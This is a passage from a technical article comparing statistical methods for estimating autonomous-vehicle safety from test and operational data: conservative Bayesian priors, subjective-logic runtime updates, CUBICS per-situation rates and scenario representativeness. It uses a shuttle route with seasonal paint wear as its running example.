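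Choosing whichever calculation gives the higher figure would defeat the purpose of a conservative method. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to select assumptions because they give the most favourable result. Before calculating, the operator should decide which assumptions about the two seasons it can defend.

That judgement can affect the result more than the driving evidence does. In the original winter-to-summer example, raising the assessor's confidence that summer is no worse from 85% to 95% raises the worst case from 0.807 to 0.885, about four times what the 1,000 winter scenarios added. Summer can be harder in some respects, as when the hedge hid the school sign.

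A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that no single prior is the most pessimistic for every purpose. A prior that is the most pessimistic for one measure of safety can give an optimistic answer for another, so an operator can't reuse it when the regulator asks a different question.

The records may be uncertain too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers cases in which an assessor does not know which kind of failure occurred. If two failures could each be of either kind, there are three possible splits: both of the first kind, one of each, or both of the second. Calculating the confidence for every split and using the lowest keeps the assessment conservative. For the shuttle, this could apply when the logs show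 two bad stops but not whether perception or planning caused them.

All these calculations treat scenarios as independent draws from the season's conditions. A thousand passes around the loop in one fine week would not be independent draws, because the light, paint and traffic would be much the same each day.

### Updating confidence during a drive

The Bayesian calculations above answer a question before a new season begins. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, with two further colleagues, adjust confidence while the system is running, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). Subjective logic describes the support for a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the support for the claim, disbelief the support against it, and uncertainty the part that the evidence has not yet settled. With *r* observations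 in favour and *s* against:

*belief = r / (r + s + 2)*

*disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)*

*uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)*

The method distinguishes a 50% success rate based on little evidence from the same rate based on a lot. One success and one failure give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. After 500 of each, belief and disbelief are both close to 0.5 and uncertainty is close to zero.

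The example is a camera-based detector of construction cones. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956 that the detector performs well enough. The detector then ran in the CARLA simulator, where its performance was checked in windows of ten frames. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

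Herd and Heinemann update the claim in two steps after each window. They first add the new evidence to the old, then move some belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from that window. Suppose two of a window's ten frames are violations. An ordinary Bayesian update would add eight successes and two failures to more than 2,400 earlier observations, and the expected success rate would fall only from 95.6% to 95.5%. In the new method, the window's disbelief is 2/12, or one sixth. If the second step moves exactly that share of belief to disbelief, belief in the claim falls from 0.96 to 0.80.

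Belief recovers slowly by design. In this example, returning to 0.95 would take about 750 windows without violations, or over 12 minutes at ten frames a second. The researchers' own claim starts with extra uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data, so it would recover faster. In their simulation, belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then slowly rose again. Uncertainty remained noticeable after a short night drive because there were few observations.

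The quick penalty is useful for an alarm, but it makes the result hard to interpret as a probability. A belief of 0.80 does not mean the detector finds 80% of cones. The method also assumes successive windows are independent. At ten frames a second, an hour without violations adds 36,000 successes, about 15 times the original test data, even if the vehicle passed the same few cones many times.

The simulator has the position of every cone, but a vehicle on a real road can't count the cones it has missed, so it would need one of the substitutes described earlier. The threshold can also hide errors. A detector could miss four of ten cones in every frame without a violation, even though the paired simulation tests showed that missing cones can change a vehicle's path.

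In this method, earlier evidence keeps its full weight until an indicator shows a violation. When checks are infrequent, Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence ages. The shuttle's operator could increase it for each month of paint wear since the June tests, but would have to choose the rate.

### Separate failure rates for each situation

A single confidence figure for cone detection still combines evidence from fog and sunshine. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy, windy, night", and keep a separate estimate for each. They weight each estimate by how often its situation occurs, much as in the sum at the start of this section, but they learn both the shares and the rates from data.

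The vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If the probability is 80% for rain and 20% for dry weather when a detection fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry one. In a made-up test with eight situations and 5,000 cycles of operation, the estimates approached the failure rates that the researchers had set, but remained less certain for rare situations.

The team then applied the method to an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. These are the results for people:

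| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The combined figure of 0.653 describes clear days well but obscures the poor result in fog, because only 22 of almost 25,000 people appeared in fog. If the 22 results were independent and the true detection rate were 0.65, the chance of five or fewer successes would be less than 1 in 10,000. But several people may have been in the same picture, which would make the evidence weaker than this calculation suggests.

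When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, the expected detection rate was still 0.653, because each situation's share came from the same images. The uncertainty was 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate. An operator could instead use each situation's share on its own route. If 5% of the people on the shuttle's loop appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the other 95% had the pooled rate, the expected rate would fall to 0.633.

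With few observations, the result depends more on the starting assumption. Switching from a pessimistic to an optimistic assumption raised the estimate for foggy dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, but changed the clear-day estimate by less than 0.001. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimated a detection rate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667, so one failure did not produce a confident estimate of zero.

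Wrong weather labels can do more damage. Suppose 1% of the clear-day evidence, about 42 observations, was mislabelled as foggy dawn or dusk. The estimate for those conditions would roughly double, from 0.25 to 0.51. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty grows with mislabelling, but by the formula for uncertainty it should fall in this case, from 0.083 to 0.030. The mislabelled estimate would look both safer and better supported.

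CUBICS assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, and it never discounts old observations. Both are problems on the shuttle's loop, where the paint wears from June to November. Low sun on a worn line would count as "clear, daytime" along with thousands of easier scenes, unless paint contrast and sun angle were separate categories. Each added category multiplies the number of situations, and many would have hardly any data. Situations that nobody has listed get no estimate.

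### Whether the tests resemble real driving

An operator can also ask whether its test scenarios occur in the same proportions as the scenarios its vehicles meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this with the total variation distance. For each category, the calculation takes the difference between its share of the tests and its share of real driving, ignoring the sign. It then adds these differences and halves the sum:

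*D = ½ (|t₁ − w₁| + |t₂ − w₂| + …)*

Here *t* is a category's share of the tests and *w* is its share of real driving. The result is 0 if the proportions match exactly and 1 if the tests and real driving have no categories in common. In the seasonal example, summer and winter are 0.05 apart.

The true shares are unknown, so the method combines observed driving with a prior estimate from sources such as traffic surveys, weather records or experts. The researchers vary the weight given to this estimate and report the resulting range of distances. If the range is wide, the operator needs more data about real driving.

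Their example combines two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 32 categories. They generated 1,600 test scenarios, with difficult conditions more common than they assumed for real driving. They report a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045 and call the tests highly representative.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the 1,600 test scenarios seem to have also served as the observations of real driving. That would explain why the distance shrinks towards zero as the prior estimate loses weight. Comparing the tests with the assumed real shares gives a distance of about 0.11. Adverse weather makes up 38% of the tests and 30% of the assumed driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that tests and estimates of real driving often come from the same limited data, and plan to address this in later work.

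Tests can also omit dangerous scenarios while the distance stays small. Leaving out the band of failures that occurs in 0.1% of scenarios would increase the distance by only 0.001, but the tests would miss 50 failures per 100,000 scenarios. The seasonal shift is 50 times as large by this measure and adds only five failures. Deliberately oversampling difficult scenarios increases the distance but may reveal more failures, and the operator can correct for it afterwards by weighting the results by the scenarios' real shares.

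### What each method assumes has stayed the same

Each of these methods lets old evidence count only if some similarity between old and new conditions holds:

| Method | What it assumes | How the shuttle's loop could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over conditions | The failure rate in each condition is unchanged | Worn paint raises the rate in ordinary daylight |
| Conservative Bayesian method | The new season is no worse, with a stated confidence | A hedge hides a sign in the supposedly easier season |
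| Subjective-logic updating | Earlier evidence still applies unless an indicator reports a violation | The shuttle misses a cyclist and no indicator reacts |
| CUBICS | The failure rate is constant within each listed situation | Low sun and worn paint both fall under "clear, daytime" |
| Representativeness measure | The categories include everything that affects failures | No category describes the contrast of the paint |

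The assumption is most explicit in the conservative Bayesian method, because an assessor has to put a number on it and defend it. This method is also the only one of the five that gives a guaranteed lower limit, provided the constraints are true and the calculation is right. CUBICS is more useful for deciding where to test next, since it shows which situations have poor results or little data. Subjective-logic updating suits an operator that wants to react within seconds and doesn't need a failure probability.

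None of the calculations can replace testing the shuttle in November conditions. As with the review of recordings, targeted tests would be more efficient than random ones. If the shuttle fails half the time on worn paint under a low sun, five drives in those conditions would give a 97% chance of at least one failure. If those conditions make up 0.1% of scenarios, random driving would need about 6,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure.
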